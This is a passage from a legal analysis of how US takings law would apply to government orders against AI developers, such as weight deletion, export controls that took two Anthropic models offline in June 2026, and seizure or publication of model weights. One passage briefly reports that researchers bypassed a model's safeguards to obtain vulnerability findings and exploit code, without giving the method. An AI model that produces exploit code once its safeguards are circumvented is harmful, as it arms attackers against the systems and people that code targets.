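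Three years later, the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns and struck down the rule. That removed the basis of *McCutchen*, and owners returned to court. The government argued that it had not physically taken anything because it had never seized the devices. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Judge Smith (2025) rejected this argument. He compared the rule to the demand for raisins in *Horne* and held that a legal requirement to destroy or surrender property can be a physical taking even if no official touches it.

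A month later, in *Lane v. United States*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas allowed a claim by a man who had owned three bump stocks. The court relied on *Darby* to hold that the rule could be authorized even though it was unlawful. In both cases, the government withdrew its argument that its power to protect public safety excused it from paying.

Slide Fire, which made most of the country's bump stocks, has the most valuable claim. It says it had to destroy more than 85,000 of them, worth $350 to $1,200 each, for a total of about $30 million to $102 million. In June 2026, Judge Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, let this claim proceed. He also allowed Slide Fire to seek the cost of destroying the devices and compensation for patents that the rule had allegedly made useless.

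These rulings awarded no money, since they decided only that the owners' claims were plausible enough to continue. Other courts have been less favorable to owners. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking, because Maryland had not kept the devices or given them to anyone else.

### An order to delete weights

A developer that had to delete its only copies of a model would rely on the 2025 and 2026 bump-stock rulings. It would argue that the government had ordered it to destroy property, as it had ordered Slide Fire to, and that it did not matter how many customers the developer still had or what the rest of the company was worth. If a court agreed, the developer would avoid the *Penn Central* test and the arguments that defeat most stop-order claims.

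The government might first reply that the bump-stock cases involved physical objects, while the law protects model weights mainly as trade secrets. A court might therefore treat the deletion order as a regulation that destroyed a trade secret's value. The developer could still argue that it had lost everything, since deletion would leave it with no model to use or sell.

*McCutchen* would help the government only if a law already restricted the model when the developer made it. Suppose Congress banned unlicensed training above a certain scale in 2027. A developer that broke the ban in 2028 would have little right to keep the resulting weights, but *McCutchen* would not help the government against the owner of a model lawfully made in 2026. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends that regulators specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement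 begins. The recommendation is meant to avoid due process claims, but it would also make takings claims easier to assess.

When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned. Smith found that it did this partly to avoid a large compensation bill. A similar exemption for existing AI models would save money, but it would not address the danger if it came from one of those models.

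The cedar case looks more promising for the government. If a model was helping people attack hospitals, officials could say they had to choose between the developer's property and everybody else's. But Virginia's officials could inspect a tree and see the fungus, and they could not protect the apples without destroying the infected cedars. A government might be able to make a model safe by having the developer disconnect it from the internet or lock the only copy in a vault. If either would have worked, the developer would argue that deletion was unnecessary.

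Compensation would depend on which copies the government ordered the developer to delete. Deleting the files on one exposed server would cost almost nothing if the developer had a backup elsewhere, but deleting every copy might destroy billions of dollars of value. The developer might also recover the cost of carrying out the deletion if the order proved unlawful. Smith allowed a similar claim by Slide Fire, reasoning that every dollar the company spent on destroying bump stocks saved the government a dollar.

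### Who must prove the danger

An owner who sues normally has to prove that the government took its property. If the government responds that the property was a nuisance, *Lucas* requires it to identify the existing legal rule that the owner's use would have broken, not just declare the use harmful.

The government also has to justify a claim of emergency. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned a company's timber while fighting wildfires in California. A lower court dismissed the company's claim, but the Federal Circuit revived it, holding that the emergency exception requires an actual emergency and imminent danger. A wildfire did not automatically excuse the government from paying for all the timber it burned.

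It may be hard to prove that an AI model poses an imminent danger. Officials might have test results showing that it could help someone build a weapon, but no evidence that anyone was about to try. They might also be unwilling to reveal how they knew about a threat. The developer would have its own tests and experts, and would know the model better than the government. But it might have to explain away its own published safety reports.

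The developer would have a harder time challenging a stop order. In *Central Eureka*, the gold mine owners argued that the order was arbitrary and had barely helped the war effort. Burton accepted that disappointingly few miners had moved to the copper mines, but thought it enough that officials had made a reasoned decision for a proper purpose. A court that followed Burton would require the developer to show that stopping a training run was unreasonable, rather than require the government to prove that the run was dangerous. Even if the developer succeeded, Burton noted that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, not compensation.

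## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline for more than two weeks without seizing anything or ordering a general shutdown. It used export controls, which require a license to send sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. There is no public sign that anyone asked for compensation, and a claim by Anthropic would probably have failed.

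### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

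At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company would need a license to send either model abroad or to give access to any "foreign person", even one living in the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a customer later alleged that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

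Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and the foreign staff of both those partners and Anthropic from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

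### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under a separate regulation, lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

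The main objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. The department had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export if the user never receives the underlying code or technology. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Lawyers also questioned how a regulation about particular countries could justify a worldwide license requirement.

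Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

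These objections matter less for compensation than they might seem to, because under *Darby*, the eviction case, an order can be unlawful and still count as authorized. Congress had put Lutnick's department in charge of most export controls on civilian technology and had never forbidden the department to control remote access. The government would have a better argument against paying if Congress had voted down the remote access bill before the letter went out.

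### What the shutdown cost

Press reports give no figure for Anthropic's losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports only a warning in the company's prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation.

Anthropic's lost sales can be roughly estimated. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported that in May the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, which comes to about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Most of that came from models that stayed online. Many subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, so their use of it would have earned Anthropic little directly. If the two new models would have brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, and half of that money went to its older models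 instead, the lost sales would be about $116 million.

Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which cited Forbes.

The effect on the company's value may have been much larger, at least temporarily. During the ban, the forecaster FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic might be worth only $627 billion after 90 days if things went badly. When the ban ended, it raised that pessimistic figure toward $720 billion, while its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. A court would be unlikely to award any of the difference, because the Supreme Court treats changes in value while the government is deciding what to do as an ordinary risk of ownership.

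The government bore none of these costs, so it had no financial reason to give Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check. Even a week's notice could have kept the models available to most American customers, though foreign users would also have kept access for that week.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company filed suit in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

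According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It alleged that the order went beyond the 2018 act and a law on emergency economic powers, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. Neither account mentions a takings claim or a demand for money.

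Legion dropped the suit after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the courts never decided.

Once Lutnick withdrew the order, there was nothing left to enjoin, but under *First English* a claim for compensation would have survived. Legion would have had trouble seeking an injunction and compensation at the same time, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a case while the same plaintiff has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. The deadline for a Tucker Act claim is six years, so Legion and Anthropic could each still sue until June 2032.

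Legion would probably lose such a case under *Omnia*, because the government had frustrated its contract without taking it over. Its best answer would be *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014). Car dealers in that case said the government had required General Motors and Chrysler to cancel the dealers' franchises as a condition of the 2009 bailouts. The Federal Circuit accepted that coercing one company can amount to taking another's property if the government meant to affect that property.

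Legion's complaint would fit that theory fairly well. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes its statement that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had acted under threat. The order was also meant to stop foreigners, such as Legion's Canadian programmers, from using the models. But the Federal Circuit required the dealers to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the bailouts. Legion would similarly have to show what it lost by going back to older models after three days with Fable 5.

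### Embargoes, frozen assets and canceled permits

Anthropic would have had more at stake than Legion, but a long line of cases would have weighed against it. In 1871, the Supreme Court remarked that an embargo could make valuable property almost worthless without anyone supposing that the government had taken it. In 1904, in a case about imported tea, it said that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

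The Federal Circuit has applied the same thinking to modern sanctions. In 1986, President Reagan barred Americans from working in Libya, and a group of engineers lost their jobs there. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the court held that the government had made their employment contracts impossible to carry out but had not taken them. Relations with Libya had also been bad enough for the engineers to expect trouble.

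*Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002) went further, because the owner lost something he already held. A Cypriot oil executive had options to buy shares in an American company. The Treasury listed him as an agent of Libya and froze his assets, and the options expired before he could use them. The Federal Circuit refused compensation, reasoning that courts had not treated the effects of valid national security measures on contract rights as takings.

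Two cases about gun imports deal with permission that the government gave and then withdrew. The government suspended and then revoked Mitchell Arms's permits to import semiautomatic rifles from Yugoslavia. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that the company's hope of selling the rifles in the United States depended entirely on the permits, so it was not a property right that came with owning the rifles. In *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), importers of Chinese weapons lost a constitutional challenge to a new ban, even though some of their goods were already on the way. The court wrote that companies in foreign trade have no guarantee that the rules will stay the same.

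Anthropic could distinguish the gun cases because it had needed no permit to sell its models. It could also point to the department's published opinions on remote access. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, whereas the engineers in *Chang* could cite no such approval.

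These facts would help with the reasonable-expectations part of the *Penn Central* test, but they would not turn access for foreigners into a property right. The government could add that Anthropic had itself warned about its Mythos model's hacking abilities and held the model back from wide release. In a future dispute, it could also quote the company's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warned there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

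The order's form would also be a problem for a takings claim. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that merely requiring a permit is not a taking, because the government might grant it. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license. A court might find the claim premature unless Anthropic had applied and the department had refused or had delayed for an extraordinarily long time.

The economic impact was small, too. If a model sells steadily for a year before a better one replaces it, 18 days is about 5 percent of its commercial life. The Lake Tahoe landowners and the apartment owner in *CCA Associates* lost despite much heavier burdens.

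Anthropic's best argument would concern the character of the government's act, since the order singled the company out. Anthropic's tests found that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Those results would support a complaint that Anthropic alone bore a burden that should have fallen on the whole industry or on nobody. They would be less useful as proof that the order was pointless, because the Supreme Court held in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that whether a regulation achieves its purpose has no bearing on whether it takes property.

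### Anthropic's decision to disable the models for everyone

Even if a court found a taking, it would still have to decide how much of the loss the order had caused. The order shut out only customers abroad and foreigners in the United States, but Anthropic complied in a way that also shut out Americans, and the government would say it should not have to pay for that part of the loss.

Anthropic could reply that it had no real choice. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let in foreigners living in the United States, and the letter threatened penalties for violations.

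That reply is strongest in the first few days. The longer an order lasts, the more time a developer has to check passports or restore access for large customers that can vouch for their staff. By the third week, a court might ask why Anthropic had not reopened Fable 5 to at least some Americans. A developer in this position should keep a record of what it tried, what each option would have cost and what officials told it.

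Anthropic also made promises when access returned, including a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It presented this as part of its own proposals for closer cooperation, so it could hardly call the computing a taking. The position would be different if officials had demanded computing as a condition of a license. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court has held that what a government demands in return for permission must be related, and roughly proportionate, to the harm the project would cause. If a court extended those rulings from land to AI, free computing to test the model in question might meet that standard, but free computing for unrelated military work probably wouldn't.

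### A permanent order or a ban on internal use

A permanent order would have raised Anthropic's losses without giving it a right to export. The rifle importer lost its market indefinitely and recovered nothing. If foreigners would have provided 40 percent of a model's revenue, a permanent ban on serving them would cost the developer that share, plus the expense of checking everyone else's nationality. The developer would still have its American customers, and a loss of about 40 percent would probably be too small to be a taking under *CCA Associates*.

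A permanent ban on selling access to anyone, Americans included, would be harder to defend as an export control, but it still might not be a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those lawfully owned before the ban. The owners could keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to look at them. Similarly, an AI developer barred from selling access could still use its model to write code, do research and help build the next model, and that internal use might be worth more than the sales.

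For this reason, an order that also covered internal use would give the developer its best claim. The June order did so in part, since Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model without a license for two weeks. If the order had covered all staff and had no end date, the company would have kept files that it could neither sell nor run. Owning property includes the right to use it at home, and Anthropic had never needed a permit for that.

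The developer would then invoke the total-loss rule in *Lucas*, though a court might not be willing to apply it to anything other than land. If the order also required the developer to delete or hand over the weights, it could rely on the bump-stock rulings too.

The government's best precedent would be *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988). With government encouragement, a company had built a plant in South Carolina to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in 1977 because he feared it would help more countries build nuclear weapons. The Federal Circuit held that the government did not have to pay for stopping a use of property that the government considered dangerous. But *Lucas*, decided four years later, requires the government to point to an existing law against the use. It might not be able to do so if a developer had lawfully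 trained a model and was running it on its own computers.

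## Trade secret cases and government custody of model weights

The export order of June 2026 left the weights of both models on Anthropic's servers. A government that wanted a model for itself, or wanted to keep it from everyone else, would try to take the weights. No American court has decided what the government would owe for them. The closest cases concern pesticide test data, cigarette recipes and books for the Library of Congress.

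### Whether weights are property

The Takings Clause protects private property without defining it, so courts look to other law, usually state law, to determine what someone owns. For weights, that nearly always means trade secret law. To claim copyright, a developer would have to persuade a court that its engineers' choices about data and design made them the human authors of billions of numbers that a computer calculated. A patent can cover a new training method but not the finished weights, and the inventor has to publish the method to get the patent.

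Patents might not support a takings claim. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Supreme Court quoted an 1882 opinion's statement that the government cannot use a patented invention without just compensation, but neither decision depended on that point. Musser notes that in 2006 the Federal Circuit rejected a constitutional claim over the government's patent infringement, and that in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel.

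Takings claims over trade secrets have stronger legal support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. The Court pointed out that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as with more tangible property. But the right lasts only as long as the owner guards the secret.

A developer that keeps its weights on secure servers and makes its cloud company promise confidentiality probably has a property interest in them, but one that posts its weights for anyone to download has no trade secret to protect. If thieves had published a model's weights a week before officials seized them, the government would argue that the developer had already lost its trade secret.

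Rivals can also make a secret less valuable without stealing it. Musser explains that a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers. A good imitation would lower the price a buyer would pay for the original weights, and therefore the compensation the government would owe for them.

### What a promise of secrecy is worth

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental tests of its pesticides, according to FindLaw. It had to give the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its products for sale. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the agency in 1978 to use one company's results when considering a rival's application, and to publish most of the safety data.

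The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data confidential | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The agency could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a rival, without consent | Yes |
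| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could use and publish data on stated terms | No |

Monsanto had argued that a general criminal law already forbade officials to leak trade secrets, but the Court held that this law did not guarantee confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in part. She saw no reason why a threat of criminal punishment gave a company less assurance than a promise in the pesticide statute, and she would have treated publication of the oldest data as a taking too.

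An AI developer should therefore get a written promise before giving officials its weights for testing. The promise should cover who may see the weights, what they may do with them and when they must delete them. A promise matters less if officials seize the weights, because the developer did not choose to hand them over.

The 1978 law also set up a payment scheme. A company had ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. After that, and until 15 years after the original submission, a rival could rely on the data if it offered to pay. If the two companies couldn't agree on a price, either could ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision was final absent fraud or misrepresentation. The Court required Monsanto to complete arbitration before bringing a Tucker Act claim. If the arbitrator awarded the full loss in the data's market value, the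 government would owe nothing.

Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI, partly because a court is less likely to strike down a statute that offers a way to get paid. The procedure could work well for safety tests that a second developer wanted to rely on. It would need much shorter periods, since ten years of exclusive use would outlast several generations of models, and it would carry some legal risk, because the Court in *Monsanto* declined to decide whether the arbitration scheme was constitutional.

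### Forced publication

In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had tried and failed to work out each other's recipes by chemical analysis, but they said a ranked list would make the task much easier.

In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked the law by two votes to one, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Judge Juan Torruella applied the *Penn Central* test and found that the companies reasonably expected to keep their recipes secret and stood to lose a great deal. The deciding factor for him was that the state could destroy a secret because publication might help, even though a narrower rule could have warned smokers about specific harmful ingredients. He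 was reluctant to apply the total-loss rule from *Lucas* to anything but land.

In his concurrence in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*, Judge Bruce Selya preferred a simpler rule. He read *Monsanto* to mean that revealing a secret is a taking whenever the owner reasonably expected it to stay secret. He also saw no reason to limit automatic takings rules to land, since land and secrets both get their value from the owner's right to exclude others. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented. He would have waited to rule until the state tried to publish a particular list, because its regulations gave the companies 60 days' notice and a chance to sue before publication.

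If officials published a model's weights so that outside researchers could look for a hidden flaw, the government would owe compensation under Selya's approach, however good its reason. Under Torruella's approach, a court would also ask whether letting a few researchers examine the weights in confidence would have worked just as well. Neither judge's reasoning had a majority, so later courts can choose between them.

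Musser says the court struck down the Massachusetts law because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. Torruella explained the injunction more narrowly, on the ground that Massachusetts had not objected that the companies should instead sue for payment afterward. A developer facing a federal order to publish its weights would have a Tucker Act claim for compensation, so it shouldn't count on an injunction, even though publication could not be undone.

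The first takings challenge to an AI disclosure law has gone badly for the developer. California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, claiming the law took its trade secrets. The next day, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown its own were unusual in content, size or preparation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to LawAI, xAI's competitors Anthropic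 and OpenAI had already complied by releasing their summaries. This probably weakened xAI's case.

xAI asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on November 18, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Its ruling may say little about takings. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a page about a brief supporting California, lists transparency, consumer protection and free speech as the key issues.

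A developer whose weights the government had published would avoid xAI's problem because it could identify the exact files it had kept secret. Musser expects more detailed disclosure laws to conflict with the Takings Clause eventually. He advises regulators to use performance standards where they can, since a company can meet a numerical target without revealing how. Where regulators need to make disclosure a condition of a license, he suggests not promising secrecy. That would reduce the risk of a takings claim, but it would also give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible.

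### Whether a copy takes anything

A government that copied a model's weights and kept the copy secret could argue that it had taken nothing. The developer would still have its files, and the weights would still be a trade secret, because sharing information with someone who must keep it confidential does not end trade secret protection. Texas already required tobacco companies to submit ingredient lists much like those Massachusetts wanted, but it kept trade secrets confidential, and the companies never challenged the Texas law.

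The developer would cite *Monsanto* in reply. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the right to exclude others is central to the definition of a trade secret, and that Monsanto's continued ability to use the data itself was irrelevant. It also held that the agency's use of data from 1972 to 1978 could be a taking even if the agency never published them.

This reply works better against a government that uses its copy than against one that only stores it. The EPA would have used Monsanto's data to help rivals get their products approved, and the Court said the secret's value lay in Monsanto's advantage over those rivals. A copy that is only stored gives nobody an advantage, so a court might find a taking and still award nothing, as the case about lawyers' pooled client funds allows.

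A developer might have a stronger takings claim if officials made it hand over a physical drive containing the weights. Valancourt Books, a small publisher run from a home in Virginia, prints rare fiction to order. In 2018, the U.S. Copyright Office demanded a free copy of each of 341 books for the Library of Congress, later reduced to 240. If the publisher refused, it faced a fine of up to $250 per book, plus the book's retail price. In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick B. Garland*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2023) held for a federal appeals court that the demand was a taking, like the demand for raisins in *Horne*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told Congress it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

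During the lawsuit, the Copyright Office offered to accept electronic copies, but the appeals court did not decide whether demanding those would also be a taking. The trial court had said it was "not at all clear" how rules developed for land would apply to digital files. Copyhype (2026) reports that the final judgment, entered this year, covers only the printed books.

Even if a drive full of weights is treated like a printed book, the government might offer the price of the drive, while the developer would want the value of the weights on it. Copyhype points out that owning a copy of a copyrighted work gives the government no right to reproduce it. Trade secret law has no equally clear rule separating the drive from the information, so a court would have to decide what the government could now do with the weights and what the developer had lost.

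A developer might also never find out that the government secretly copied its model weights. The six-year deadline for a Tucker Act claim can start later if the government concealed what it did, but the developer would still need evidence, and officials could withhold it on national security grounds.

### The cost of four government actions

Suppose a developer spent $1.6 billion training a model. The model earns $300 million after running costs in its first month, and this income then falls by 10 percent a month as competitors release better models, for a lifetime total of $3 billion. Suppose also that the cost of training an equally good model halves every six months. Under these assumed figures, the two usual measures of the model's value, its future income and its replacement cost, both shrink quickly.

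| Months after release | Cost of training an equal model | Income still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 million | $3,000 million |
| 6 | $800 million | $1,594 million |
| 12 | $400 million | $847 million |

Courts value property on the day of the taking, so whether a taking happened in June or December could change the award by almost half. A buyer would consider only what the model could still earn and what it would cost to build another, so the developer's original spending would not set the price.

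Suppose the government acts six months after release. It could make a secret copy of the weights, take exclusive custody of them so that the developer can't use them, run a copy for its own agencies, or publish them. The table assumes that retraining takes four months and that publication would destroy 60 percent of the model's remaining income. It also assumes that federal agencies had provided 5 percent of the model's income and stop buying once they have their own copy.

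| Government action | Loss by replacement cost | Loss by lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copy, never used | $0 | $0 |
| Exclusive custody for 90 days | No useful figure, since retraining takes longer | $432 million |
| Permanent exclusive custody | $1,348 million | $1,594 million |
| Use by federal agencies | $0 | $80 million |
| Publication | $800 million | $957 million |

For permanent custody, the replacement figure includes $800 million for retraining and $548 million in income lost during the four months retraining takes. The government would argue that a sensible developer would retrain and lose less overall. The developer could answer that it needed its chips for its next model, and that rebuilding the old one would put it further behind. Permanent deletion would cause the same loss, although the government might have a stronger case for not paying if the model was dangerous.

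Putting the loss from a secret copy at zero leaves out the risk of a leak. A buyer who thought the copy had a 2 percent chance of becoming public might pay about $19 million less for the model. A court could easily reject that loss as speculative, at least while the copy stayed secret.

When federal agencies use the weights, the developer loses the $80 million it would have earned from them. If the agencies had never been customers, the developer could ask for the license fee a willing user would have paid, much as the owner of a requisitioned data center can ask for rent. Under the owner's-loss rule, it couldn't demand the $800 million the government saved by not training its own model.

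Publication is the hardest to value by replacement cost, because it gives the model to every rival at once and the developer can't make it secret again by retraining it. The cost of reproducing the model, about $800 million, limits only what a single rival would pay for the secret, ignoring the delay. Lost income is a better guide, provided the developer can separate income from the weights from income due to its brand, staff and software. If a court attributed only half the income to the weights, the $957 million would become about $480 million.

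### Statutes that pay for use or secrecy

Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, the government can use any patented invention without permission. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction. If a contractor uses the invention for the government with the government's consent, the owner must sue the government, not the contractor.

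If a developer held a patent on a training method, the government could have a rival use the method for defense work and pay the developer a royalty afterward, perhaps many years afterward. Hughes Aircraft sued in 1973 over a satellite control system and did not win damages until 1994, when the court set the royalty at 1 percent of the satellites' cost.

Section 1498 also covers copyrights, so it matters more whether weights are copyrightable, which is doubtful. If a court held that they were, copying them would be infringement, and the developer could claim compensation without proving a taking. Running them would probably also infringe, because a computer copies a program into its memory to run it, as Copyhype notes. The award must include at least the minimum statutory damages, currently $750 per work, and the developer might receive only that minimum for a copy the government only stored.

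The section does not mention trade secrets. The main federal trade secret statute also exempts lawful activity by the government, so a developer couldn't simply sue officials as it would sue a competitor. It would have to claim a taking or, if officials had promised to keep the weights confidential, a breach of contract.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent on an invention whose disclosure could harm national security. The Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. In peacetime, an order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. Once the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the applicant can ask the agency that requested the order to pay for the damage caused by the secrecy and for any use the government makes of the invention. If they can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of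 what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more.

Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act apply to patent applications, so they would fit a new training method much better than a set of weights. If a developer never applied for a patent, the Patent Office couldn't order it to keep the method secret, but the developer couldn't claim compensation under the act either.

### Withholding a discovery without an order

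On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the U.S. government first, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods from the public. Digg, summarizing a New York Times report, said the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

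On these facts, neither company would have much of a takings claim, because they chose to keep the methods secret and were asked rather than ordered to do so. A legal ban on publishing would raise a free speech problem, but it might cost the companies little, since a method of breaking encryption has few lawful buyers apart from governments. The methods will also lose value as organizations change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

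The companies would have a better claim if the NSA took the details without paying and used them to read foreign messages. The government would answer that the companies had volunteered the details. As with Monsanto's data, much would depend on whether officials had promised, before receiving the details, to use them only for defense.

### Early access and free consent

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Ordinary participation is unlikely to be a taking. Officials can test a model by sending it questions on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights, while the developer continues preparing for release. Under *Monsanto*, the government may also ask for trade secrets in return for a benefit if the company knows the terms and they are rationally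 related to a legitimate purpose.

The government's argument that a company consented is weaker if the company got nothing in return. In *Horne*, the raisin growers already had the right to sell their crop. Torruella made a similar point about tobacco companies in Massachusetts, since letting a company sell a lawful product is not a special benefit. In *Valancourt*, the government argued that the publisher had exchanged its books for copyright protection, but a publisher gets copyright automatically and keeps it even if it sends no books.

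The owner must also have a real option to refuse. The government told the court that Valancourt could have avoided the demand by giving up its copyrights at no cost, but Srinivasan found no statute, regulation or guidance that said so. The only published instructions mentioned a $125 fee for recording the abandonment of a copyright. Government lawyers did not describe the free option until after the publisher sued.

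The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. This helps the government show that early access is voluntary, but it also weakens the argument that developers get something in return for that access, because they can already release their models without a license. An October 2026 Lawfare article called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline that June, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

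A developer that agreed to 30 days of testing because it feared similar treatment would still need evidence that the government pressured it. A general worry about angering officials probably wouldn't be enough. A message that the Commerce Department would block the model unless the developer handed over its weights would be much stronger evidence, especially if officials wanted to keep the weights after testing or share them with a rival.

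If Congress created a licensing system for the most capable models, the government would have a benefit to offer. It could argue that a license to release a dangerous model resembles a license to sell a dangerous pesticide, and that a developer who applied for one had accepted the published terms. That argument would be weaker for a model already on the market that its developer had lawfully released without a license.

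## Plans to take shares in AI companies

A government that wanted an AI developer's compute, weights and staff together might try to take control of the company instead of seizing its property. The company would keep its contracts, trade secrets and employment agreements, because only the people in charge would have changed.

Computing contracts are a large part of the appeal of taking shares in an AI company. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the government controlled Anthropic, it could use the chips Anthropic leases in other companies' data centers, unless a lease let the supplier cancel after a change of control. Seizing Anthropic's own property would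 not automatically give the government the right to use those chips.

In 1943 and 1952, the government took possession of working mines and mills but did not take shares in the companies that owned them. Two ideas from 2026 involve taking shares in AI companies.

### Sanders's tax on AI stock

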